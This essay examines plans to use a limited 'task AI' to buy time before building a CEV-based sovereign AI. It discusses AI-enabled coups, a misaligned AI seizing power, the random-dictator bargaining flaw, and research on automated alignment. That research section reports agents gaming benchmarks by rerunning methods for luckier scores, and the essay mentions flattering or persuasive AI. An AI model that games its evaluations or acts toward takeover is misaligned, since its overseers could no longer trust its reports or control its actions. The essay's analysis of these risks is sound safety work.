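*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research organization Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse to help. AIs that did those jobs would remove this check unless their makers built them to refuse too.

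A task AI project starts with much of what the plotters of such a coup would need. It has an obedient AI more capable than anyone else's, and its plan requires it to keep others from catching up. One safeguard against a coup is for several independent institutions to have AIs of similar strength, so that none can overpower the rest, but a pivotal act deliberately removes that safeguard. The operators could reduce the danger by letting outsiders monitor every order, but monitors without a comparable AI could do little about an order they opposed.

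A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that attempting such a coup makes it much easier for a misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotter has to trust the AI with the takeover and can't easily use other people to control it. Similarly, an operator who turned on the others would remove the people best placed to notice the task AI malfunctioning. The risks of abuse and AI failure are therefore linked, because a group that became less trustworthy would also get worse at catching errors.

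Wei Dai worries instead that honest operators may lose their good judgment. Image-recognition systems can fail badly on pictures unlike those in their training, and human values may likewise give sensible answers only in situations fairly close to familiar ones. An AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It could create irresistible options, like much stronger versions of today's addictive games. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, even while sincerely trying to help. The plan depends heavily on human judgment, because a task AI leaves the long-term decisions to people.

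One reply is that people can reason explicitly as well as react, and often notice when an argument conflicts with an intuition. Reasoning has also helped people cope fairly well with a world very unlike the one they evolved in. A second reply is that careful operators would use the AI only for the pivotal act and would never face most of these temptations. This would make a failure of judgment less likely, but the plan would still depend on their judgment just as much.

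An AI built to know little about human minds would be bad at inventing addictive experiences or persuasive arguments, which would reduce two of the dangers Wei Dai describes, but its operators would still gain power suddenly. The protection would disappear if the operators built a second AI to help them with philosophy, which they might well want to do when deciding what a sovereign should aim at.

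### Time pressure inside the group

Soares thinks that simply choosing not to rush can solve much of the problem. Thomas Cederborg (2024) argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that a group controlling a task AI might rush anyway, because its members could have reasons to act before they lose influence over the decision.

Cederborg makes very generous assumptions to isolate this problem. A project has been enhancing its own members' abilities and tries each new version of the treatment on only a quarter of them, in case of side effects. It launches a limited AI that uploads everyone, removes all pressure from rivals and keeps the whole group calm and sane indefinitely. The AI also guarantees that any sovereign they build will have exactly the goal the group gives it. A majority can vote to launch a sovereign or to take away the rights of members whose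 treatment has gone wrong. One proposal for the sovereign's goal is already popular, and nobody has found a serious fault in it, but the group plans to study it for a long time.

Then the most recently enhanced members realize that the treatment has changed their values. For example, they might now object to fragile technical plans even where failure would do no harm. The others could discover this at any moment and vote to exclude them, leaving them no say in how the sovereign interprets people's wishes or what safeguards it has. Their best chance to protect what they now care about is to get the popular proposal launched soon.

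They might succeed, because a treatment that makes people good at explaining new ideas probably also makes them persuasive. They could also use partly true arguments, for example that the AI running their environment could be manipulating the group, or that the next treatment could produce a powerful person with alien values who hides the change.

The group could then give a sovereign a badly flawed goal that it had never properly examined. The group's members might be clever enough to build the limited AI and still miss the flaw. Putting a person on the moon takes different skills from predicting how a moon program will affect society, and selecting people for one skill might even select against the other.

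A faction that holds power during the interim can have an incentive to launch its sovereign before the proposal has been fully checked. Suppose it thinks the proposal has a 20% chance of a fatal flaw, and values its preferred outcome at 1 and a ruined one at 0. Launching now is worth 0.8. If it waits, the group will find and fix any flaw, but the faction has a 70% chance of losing control to people whose sovereign it values at only 0.5. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the faction prefers to launch. If it valued the others' sovereign at 0.9, waiting would be worth 0.93 and it would prefer to wait. One remedy is therefore to guarantee in advance that every faction will get an acceptable outcome even if it loses control.

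Cederborg acknowledges that each detail makes the story less likely, and that the changed members might confess instead. He offers it as one of many possible paths, and argues that anyone who thinks we already know enough about what goals to give a sovereign would have to rule out all of them. No plan could meet a standard that strict, and the story of hidden changes in values is too specific to add much to the yearly risk.

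His second case is more worrying because it needs only ordinary politics. A large population controls the limited AI, and launching a sovereign requires two-thirds of the vote. One side has enough votes, but a minority with different values grows every year. If the majority had 72% and lost one percentage point a year, it would drop below two-thirds within six years. A research program planned for thirty years would then face a six-year deadline, even with no rival project.

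A rule requiring two votes, ten years apart, before a launch would remove the advantage of a quick majority. But a side that expected to lose the second vote would have a strong reason to abolish the rule while it still had the power to. The task AI could enforce the rule against everybody, but it would then be overruling the people who are supposed to direct it.

Cederborg concludes that people should start looking for flaws in proposed goals now, before anyone has a task AI. If the faction in the example had known of a fatal flaw, it would have had no reason to hurry. The search can help even if it doesn't produce a good goal, because identifying a feature that any acceptable goal must have would rule out some dangerous proposals. This advice is sound even for someone who doubts the scenario.

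### Bans without an end date

Since rivals would rebuild after a single attack, a thirty-year interim probably requires continuous enforcement. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an early version of this idea, a powerful but limited AI that would keep things on the planet under control while people worked out how to create superintelligence safely. In a journal article the following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he gave this AI mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. The AI might delay superintelligence until people understood it better, or prevent it forever.

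The online reference page *Nanny AI* describes an AI that would, among other things, reinterpret its goals when people asked it to, prevent any technology that would hinder it, and hand control to another AI at a predetermined time. The page also reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making such an AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, the first stage would be about as hard as the second.

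Their objection applies much more strongly to enforcing a ban than to a single job. More enforcement always helps a little, because another camera or inspection makes a hidden project slightly less likely. The AI would also have to apply the ban to methods invented after the operators wrote the order.

Whether an AI that enforces a ban is still a task AI depends mostly on who can end its work:

| Arrangement | When the AI stops | Main weakness |
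|---|---|---|
| One act | When it has finished | Rivals rebuild |
| A limited order, renewed every year | Each year, unless the operators renew the order | The operators have to stay trustworthy for decades |
| Enforcement until a set date | On that date | The research may not be finished |
| Enforcement until the operators cancel it | When they say so | They may become unable to judge or overrule the AI |
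| Permanent enforcement | Never | Nobody can correct a mistake in the order |

An AI that enforces a ban permanently has an open-ended goal and acts on its own authority, so it is a sovereign, though its goal is much narrower than CEV. An AI that acts on yearly orders remains a task AI, but its operators face thirty years of temptation. An AI told to enforce the ban until further notice is a task AI in name, but remains one in practice only while its operators understand what it is doing well enough to know when to stop it. Setting an end date avoids relying on the operators but creates a deadline. If the AI hands over control after thirty years and the research takes forty, the deadline brings back the time pressure that the plan was designed to remove.

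Any long ban also needs an exception for the people learning to build the sovereign, because their research will closely resemble what the ban forbids. An AI told to stop all dangerous projects would have good reason to stop theirs, so the operators have to tell it whose research to permit. Whoever gets that permission will have a large advantage in shaping the future. By giving an order that looks purely defensive, the operators therefore already make part of the decision that everybody was supposed to postpone.

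The operators could shorten their time in power by using the task AI to develop detection equipment and handing enforcement to governments. In the comments on *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Haydn Belfield argued that governments can agree on arms control faster than pessimists assume. The New START treaty took about two years, and countries signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 after Britain proposed it in August 1968. He suggested starting with an agreement among the major states, followed by measures against proliferation and then bans on companies and individuals. Rob Bensinger doubted that there would be time for this without a pivotal act, and he expected that people would eventually be able to train a world-destroying AI on a personal computer. After a successful act, governments would be much more likely to have the few years Belfield's agreements would take. But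 the biological weapons treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after signing it. Governments would therefore need much stronger verification before the operators could safely step aside.

### The long reflection

Some philosophers have proposed using a period of safety for more than technical research. In *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in *What is existential security*, Toby Ord divides humanity's task into three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. Humanity then works out what kind of future would be best, in a period Ord calls the Long Reflection, and only afterwards sets about achieving it. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage from the book that describes this as having "room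 to breathe".

The long reflection resembles the two-stage plan, but the proposed lengths are very different. According to the forum's entry *Long reflection*, the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years, and Wei Dai has written of thousands or millions of years. Ord's definition requires risk to stay low because even a small constant risk eventually makes catastrophe almost certain. At a risk of 0.5% a year, a thirty-year research program has good odds, but the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 0.7%. For a 90% chance of surviving a million years, the yearly risk would have to be below about one in nine million. A ban enforced by a task AI and a changing group of operators is far less safe than that, so it could support the technical research but not a reflection as long as MacAskill suggests.

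Soares cites the long reflection with approval but says a short one is better if it is enough. He thinks it might take little calendar time if uploaded people or aligned AIs did much of the thinking. At 10,000 times normal speed, a thousand years of thought would take about five weeks, and a million years would take a century. But then the uploads would do the reflecting while everyone else waited. Fifty people who spent a thousand years discussing ethics might become much wiser or might just drift far from everyone else, and outsiders might not be able to tell which had happened. A fast reflection therefore shortens the operators' time in power but leaves a small group to decide what the future should be like. A slower one that includes everybody gives the operators more time in which they could misuse the AI.

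## Building the second AI around extrapolated volition

If people reflect for a thousand years, somebody has to hold power in the meantime. A sovereign guided by CEV would instead predict where their reflection would lead and act on the prediction. This could make the interim much shorter, but only if people can specify the prediction well enough to trust a superintelligence with it.

### How CEV turns many minds into one goal

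Arbital's version starts with everyone alive at the time. The AI models how each person makes decisions, then improves the model in three ways. First, it adds knowledge. Fred asks for box A, but if he knew which box held the diamond, he would ask for that one. Second, it lets the model consider more arguments. Someone bent on revenge against the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Third, it gives the model better self-understanding. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might change their mind after seeing a printout of their emotions that showed mostly bitterness toward the wearers.

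Yudkowsky's 2004 description adds that the AI should model people growing up together, because someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would become a different person. It also gives three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable a wish is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

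The AI then looks for agreement among the extrapolated wishes, giving more weight to strong, clear ones. A minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow. Yudkowsky thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

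Where people would still disagree, the AI should not intervene. For example, if nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI prevents the former and lets people choose their own toppings. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI of this kind calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way instead of guessing.

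Arbital treats a failure to find any agreement as a sign that the designers chose a silly definition. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions, and no consistent scoring of toppings fits those choices. But others can still help that person, for instance by making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

Some disputes have no neutral outcome, though. If half of humanity would want to ban the creation of conscious minds as servants and the other half would want to allow it, an AI that does nothing sides with the second half. The procedure therefore needs a rule for settling real conflicts, and that rule has caused much of the trouble with CEV.

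### An agreement made before anyone knows the answer

CEV is useful in the two-stage plan long before anybody builds a sovereign, because it gives rival parties something to agree on while they still disagree about what the future should be like. Arbital's analogy is two physicists who disagree about the electron's mass but agree that experiment should settle it. If one believes the mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams, neither wants an AI to believe a compromise value of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams.

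Arbital also argues that nobody can easily persuade others to prefer one person's extrapolated volition. If Alice asks Carol to support an AI that follows Alice's volition rather than Bob's, Carol has a reason to agree only if she expects Alice's to be closer to her own. But then Carol might as well ask for an AI that takes everyone's volition into account.

The agreement should be easiest to reach while nobody knows who will control the task AI. As an invented example, suppose five projects are equally likely to build it first. Each values a sovereign that pursues the project's own goals at 1, a CEV sovereign at 0.6 and a rival's sovereign at 0.2. Without an agreement, each project expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, which is less than 0.6, so all five prefer CEV. But once a project wins, it can get 1 by breaking the agreement. The others need some way to hold it to its promise, and Arbital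 suggests commitments or checks and balances without specifying any.

The parties also have to agree on whose minds the AI will model:

| Group | Modeled? | Arbital's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Living adults | Yes | They are part of today's politics, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary |
| Young children, uncontacted tribes and frozen patients whom doctors could revive | Yes | They will live in the resulting future, and ignoring powerless living people seems unfair |
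| The dead | No | The extrapolated living can include them if that seems fair |
| Other mammals | No | Including them could be a permanent mistake, and people who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them |
| Intelligent aliens | No | Their wishes might be horrifying, and they aren't here to object |

One reader of the page doubted that this boundary is an obvious one for everyone to agree on. A rich person might want weight in proportion to their present influence, and a parent of many children might want future generations to count. The reader also pointed out that if the purpose is to avoid conflict, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and the plan needs their cooperation.

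A commenter on Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* made a similar point about states, arguing that a government with a strong military will compare any proposal with what it could get by acting alone. The powerful have a reason to accept equal weights only while they are unsure of winning. These objections seriously weaken the case for CEV as a way to secure agreement, even if equal weights are the fairest choice.

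### Checking the answer without choosing it

Inspecting a CEV sovereign's plans before running it helps to catch mistakes but also tempts the inspectors to substitute their own values. Arbital's example is a CEV sovereign built by the ancient Greeks. If they had looked at its plans, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle, and overridden it. If they had honorably refused to look, an unnoticed error might have turned their world into paperclips.

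Arbital suggests a compromise in which a single judge looks at the predicted result and can only approve or veto it. After a veto, the programmers learn nothing more, so they can't use the judge's objections to steer the result toward their own tastes. To enforce this, Arbital suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that a veto sets off. The judge is also at risk from the simulated future itself, which could contain things that take over the mind of anyone who sees them.

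The judge protects much less against disaster if the programmers can simply try again after a refusal. Suppose nine in ten definitions of CEV contain a fatal flaw, and the judge approves every good definition but also one in ten of the bad ones. A single attempt produces a good sovereign 10% of the time, a disaster 9% of the time and a safe stop 81% of the time. If the programmers can keep rewriting the definition until one passes, they eventually get a good sovereign about 53% of the time and a disaster about 47% of the time. Arbital similarly warns that after a dozen tries, the version that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

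Another safeguard covers a result that the builders find intolerable even though it contains no error. In Arbital's example, 90% of people would happily own artificial people as slaves, even after a faithful extrapolation. The builders wouldn't have to accept this out of fairness to the 90%, because the slaves deserve fairness too.

To deal with such a case, the AI would first work out everyone's CEV. It would then extrapolate only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and let them vote yes or no on the result but not change it. If they voted no, the AI would compute a fallback, again starting from all living people but leaving out any part of their extrapolated thinking that would disregard others if it had unchecked power. If the extrapolated contributors rejected the fallback too, the AI would shut down safely.

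Arbital calls the fallback poetic justice, since people who think it acceptable to act unilaterally can hardly complain when others unilaterally leave that part of them out. The people the AI models must also not be concerned about being checked, or the check would influence the answer. Contributors likewise have to judge whether the result is tolerable, not whether refusing might get them something better.

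An outsider might accept this arrangement because the contributors can block a result but not write one. But a final refusal returns the world to the interim, with the operators still in charge, so the arrangement depends heavily on the AI removing strategic motives from the vote. The vote also relies on the same extrapolation method as the result it checks, so if that method is faulty, only the living judge provides an independent check.

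### When one percent want a hell

The flaw Cederborg found was in the rule for settling conflicts. In 2009, Nick Bostrom suggested that a person torn between moral theories could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates. Arbital's 2016 page on CEV borrowed the idea but had the delegates represent individual people instead. The delegates bargain as if the AI will settle the matter by drawing one vote at random, although it never does. This protects minorities, because a majority can't ignore people who might win the draw.

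Suppose that 99% of people want a heaven worth 1 to each of them, with an empty universe worth 0. The remaining 1% sincerely want a hell for everybody else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the delegates fail to agree, the 99% expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than an empty universe. The 99% would therefore concede almost anything to avoid the draw, even letting the 1% use all the resources in the universe.

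If a fraction f of people want a hell b times as bad as heaven is good, the baseline for everyone else is (1 − f) − f × b. This is negative whenever f is larger than 1/(1 + b). If b is 100, slightly under 1% of people are enough to make it negative. If b is a million, one person in a million is enough, or about 8,000 out of eight billion.

The concession can itself be horrible. If heaven is worth 1, hell is worth −1,000,000, and 1% of people want everyone else in hell, the baseline for everyone else is about −9,999. The 1% might prefer a guaranteed punishment worth −5,000 to a 1% chance of the full hell. Both sides would then vote for the lesser punishment. In Cederborg's example of such a punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each "heretic", designed so that this person cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

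Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023, calling it more than sufficient reason not to bargain from a random dictator. He also wrote that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He now thought that people of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV, even with a long time to deliberate. If he is right, building the second AI will take much more capable people as well as a theory of alignment, so intelligence enhancement or uploading in the interim is close to a requirement.

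One commenter on Cederborg's post guessed that nobody's extrapolated volition is like this, because people who advocate eternal torture are confused and would change their minds on reflection. The commenter also thought that artificial minds, unlike evolved ones, might feel happiness as intensely as suffering. If so, b could be close to 1, and the fanatics would need to make up about half of humanity.

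Cederborg replied that whatever the population, this rule gives the most influence to whoever is most determined to hurt others. One such person among eight billion would be enough if b were above eight billion, and a superintelligence that can create 10¹⁵ victims for every living person might make b that large. The contributors' vote could well have prevented this, since their extrapolated selves would presumably refuse a hell and the fallback would exclude the people who wanted one. Yudkowsky doesn't rely on this defense in his note, and it would be unwise to keep a known flaw because a later check might catch it.

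### Terrible for some people even if it works

The rule is hard to replace. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) describes problems with some obvious alternatives. If delegates could vote only for actions that make nobody worse off, they would have no options, because among billions of people every action, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off. If the designers dropped the random draw, a united 51% who mildly enjoyed hurting the other 49% could do so as much as they liked. Ordinary politics restrains such a majority because oppression takes resources and risks civil war, but a superintelligence would remove that restraint.

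A third rule rescales everyone's scores to have the same variance and then adds them up. This gives control to someone like Bob, who wants exactly one outcome and considers all the others equally worthless. If there are N possible outcomes, rescaling makes Bob's favorite worth about √N more to him than any other. An ordinary person whose scores are evenly spread from worst to best has a range of only about 3.5. With 10²⁴ possible outcomes, Bob's favorite gets about a trillion points from him, and eight billion such people who all think it the worst outcome can offset only about 28 billion.

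Cederborg thinks these failures have a common cause. A group is a different type of thing from its members, so serving the group can be bad for a member, just as carrying out a man's wish to become software could kill every cell in his body. The group also has no will until someone chooses a rule for combining its members' wishes, and different rules produce very different wills. Some of these wills would be worse than extinction for particular people, even if the AI worked as its designers intended.

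As a remedy, Cederborg favors giving each person real influence over which wishes about that person the AI adopts. In his earlier post, he suggested that a wish about Steve should count only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. This removes the fanatics' threat, but it also means the AI no longer simply does what the group wants. Suppose everyone except Dave wants the AI to make him stop liking to crack his knuckles, and nobody has any views about rights or autonomy. An AI that serves the group would change Dave, but one that follows Cederborg's rule would not.

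A fanatic might sincerely believe that torment would save Steve's soul, so the rule still needs a definition of concern for his well-being. It also doesn't obviously protect minds that don't exist yet, such as the slaves in Arbital's example. Cederborg himself calls this kind of influence necessary but far from sufficient.

He goes too far when he argues that Steve, without such influence, has no reason to expect help rather than harm. Most people wish strangers mildly well, and Yudkowsky's original description gives extra weight to strong objections. But people can want more protection against a terrible outcome than other people's goodwill, even if they don't think that outcome is likely.

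The interim must leave time to examine the sovereign's goal, even after people know how to give an AI a goal. The bargaining flaw went unnoticed on a fairly prominent page from 2016 until about 2023. Suppose a proposed goal has three such flaws, each with a 10% chance per year of being found and fixed, and that launching with any of them left is fatal. The chance that people will have found and fixed all three is about 28% within ten years and about 88% within thirty.

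Each year of waiting also carries a risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 5%, the best time to launch is after about 20 years, and the overall chance of success is 24%. If it is 2%, the best time is after about 27 years, with a 48% chance of success. If it is 0.5%, the best time is after about 40 years, with a 78% chance. A safer interim therefore makes people more likely to survive it and lets them search for flaws longer. Any flaw they find before the pivotal act also shortens the wait.

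### What the first AI can pass on to the second

Besides buying time, a task AI that follows its operators' instructions could help them work out how to align a sovereign with human values. Seth Herd, who writes about how developers might align the first AGIs, called this approach *Intent alignment as a stepping-stone to value alignment* in the title of a November 2024 post. In the discussion under Cederborg's 2025 post, Herd argued that an instruction-following AI is easier to build and more likely to be built, partly because developers would rather have an AI that serves their own goals than everyone's.

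Herd isn't very confident that this will go well, and puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at around 50%. He worries that hurried people working with a flattering AI could easily ruin the work on its successor. But he doesn't want them to take so long that a vicious person gets control of the obedient AI and keeps it.

*Intent alignment seems incoherent* raises a more basic objection. One person's urges conflict, and a group's conflict even more, so an AI that tries to serve its developers' "intent" has to decide what they really want. Intent alignment then either becomes something very close to CEV or is incoherent. This is much less of a problem when the AI is told to paint cars than when it is told to help design a good sovereign, because the design task has no clear stopping point and the right design depends on what the operators would accept after thinking it over.

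Cederborg told Herd that nobody can delegate the choice of a sovereign's goal to an AI, however clever it is. Someone must first decide how to settle disagreements among people who disagree about how to settle them. He is right, but an AI could still help with the analysis. One line of arithmetic shows the flaw in the random-dictator rule, yet people missed it for seven years. An AI that searched proposed rules for similar flaws might have found it in a day. The operators would still have to ask for the search and decide which results are unacceptable.

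Cederborg and Chi, in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, doubt that such help can be both powerful and neutral. An assistant that helps people achieve "what we want" needs some definition of "we", and the more it does by itself, the more that definition shapes the answer. Developers also train current models to follow particular moral ideas, which may influence their advice about what a sovereign should value. Cederborg and Chi accept that a carefully built assistant could speed up the work somewhat, for example one that is no smarter than people but has an unusual perspective.

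They also warn that methods for correcting an AI might work on a task AI but fail on a sovereign. A group under pressure might launch a sovereign believing it could still correct the AI, because the same method had worked on the task AI.

This problem extends to most of the task AI's safety features. Limits on effort and impact are meant to make an AI stop, whereas a sovereign has to keep working on an open-ended goal. An AI whose builders kept it ignorant of human minds is nearly the opposite of one that has to extrapolate what billions of people would want. The most useful thing to carry over would be a reliable way to give an AI a chosen goal and preserve it as the AI becomes more capable. The second most useful would be the ability to follow instructions as the speaker intended. If the first project succeeds mainly by restricting its AI, it could end the acute risk period and still leave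 the builders of the second AI with most of their work to do.

### How much alignment research AI can do now

AI is already good at alignment research when a score shows whether a method works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes a 2026 experiment at Anthropic in which Claude agents tried to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip and looked at the scores, repeating this cycle for up to two days. The best methods reduced all ten problems and also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

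For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

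Chen and colleagues also tested something closer to a task AI helping to align its successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that AI agents could outperform people at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

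These results make it more plausible that a task AI could do a large share of the technical work on a sovereign. The gap in ability between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 was tiny, though, at 156 to 158 on one index. The agents also had scores to aim at, but no benchmark shows whether a definition of extrapolated volition is right. Even with scores and monitoring, 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier result. None of these became the reported method for any problem, but similar cheating would be much harder to catch in an argument about what people would want on reflection.

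Models are much worse at judging research than at raising scores. In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

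The test is small, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. A commenter on *TASTE* also estimated that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the best model did very little thinking. Still, doing well on other tests evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on this one. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing their disagreements, so it isn't clear what good judgment would look like on the hardest questions.

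*Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using AI's strength at experiments to improve how people evaluate harder work. For instance, AI researchers could run many tests of how to detect a model that is secretly working against its users. That seems a sensible use of the interim. It would help people check whether a sovereign has the goal they chose, but it would be much less help in deciding whether they should have chosen that goal.

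### The case for never building a sovereign

If a sovereign's goal is so hard to get right, people could decide never to build one. Charbel-Raphaël took this position in response to an earlier post by Cederborg. Cederborg replied, in effect, that finding flaws in proposed goals still reduces the danger as long as somebody might eventually build a sovereign anyway.

Much of the case for refusing follows from Cederborg's own work. A sovereign takes no further orders, so an undetected flaw in its goal could last forever. Reasonable-looking ways of combining people's wishes have turned out to allow disastrous outcomes, and there is no will of humanity against which to check which way is correct. AIs that carry out bounded tasks could still cure diseases and develop new technology, while people kept the ability to change their minds.

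Without a sovereign AI, people have to prevent rogue ones for as long as anyone could build them, and even a small yearly risk eventually makes catastrophe nearly certain. If the operators of a task AI do this work, they also keep their power indefinitely. Refusing to build a sovereign is therefore safe in the long run only if ordinary institutions can bring the yearly risk close to zero and keep it there.

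Another possibility is to divide the universe's resources among different groups, each of which could live by its own values. This would suit groups that want incompatible things, and powerful governments might accept it more readily than giving everyone equal weight. It would also remove the need to work out a single will for humanity.

Suppose one sovereign has a 20% chance of making the whole future terrible. If ten groups each controlled a tenth of the future, each with an independent 20% chance of making its share terrible, the chance that all ten would fail is about one in ten million, but the chance that at least one would fail is about 89%. On average, 20% of the future would be terrible in either case. Division therefore appeals to people who most want to avoid losing everything, and much less to people who most want to avoid a terrible outcome anywhere.

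Dividing the future early would also conflict with the advice in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* to make no lasting decisions until the danger has passed. Today's groups would fix the shares, and later generations might think both the groups and the borders foolish. People born in a fanatic's share would have had no say. They would need at least a right to leave, and somebody would have to enforce both that right and a ban on attacking other shares or filling one's own with victims.

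An AI that enforced those few rules forever would be a sovereign, like one that enforces a permanent ban. Its makers would not have to decide what a good life is, but they would have to define "victim" well enough that no superintelligence in any share could find a way around the definition.
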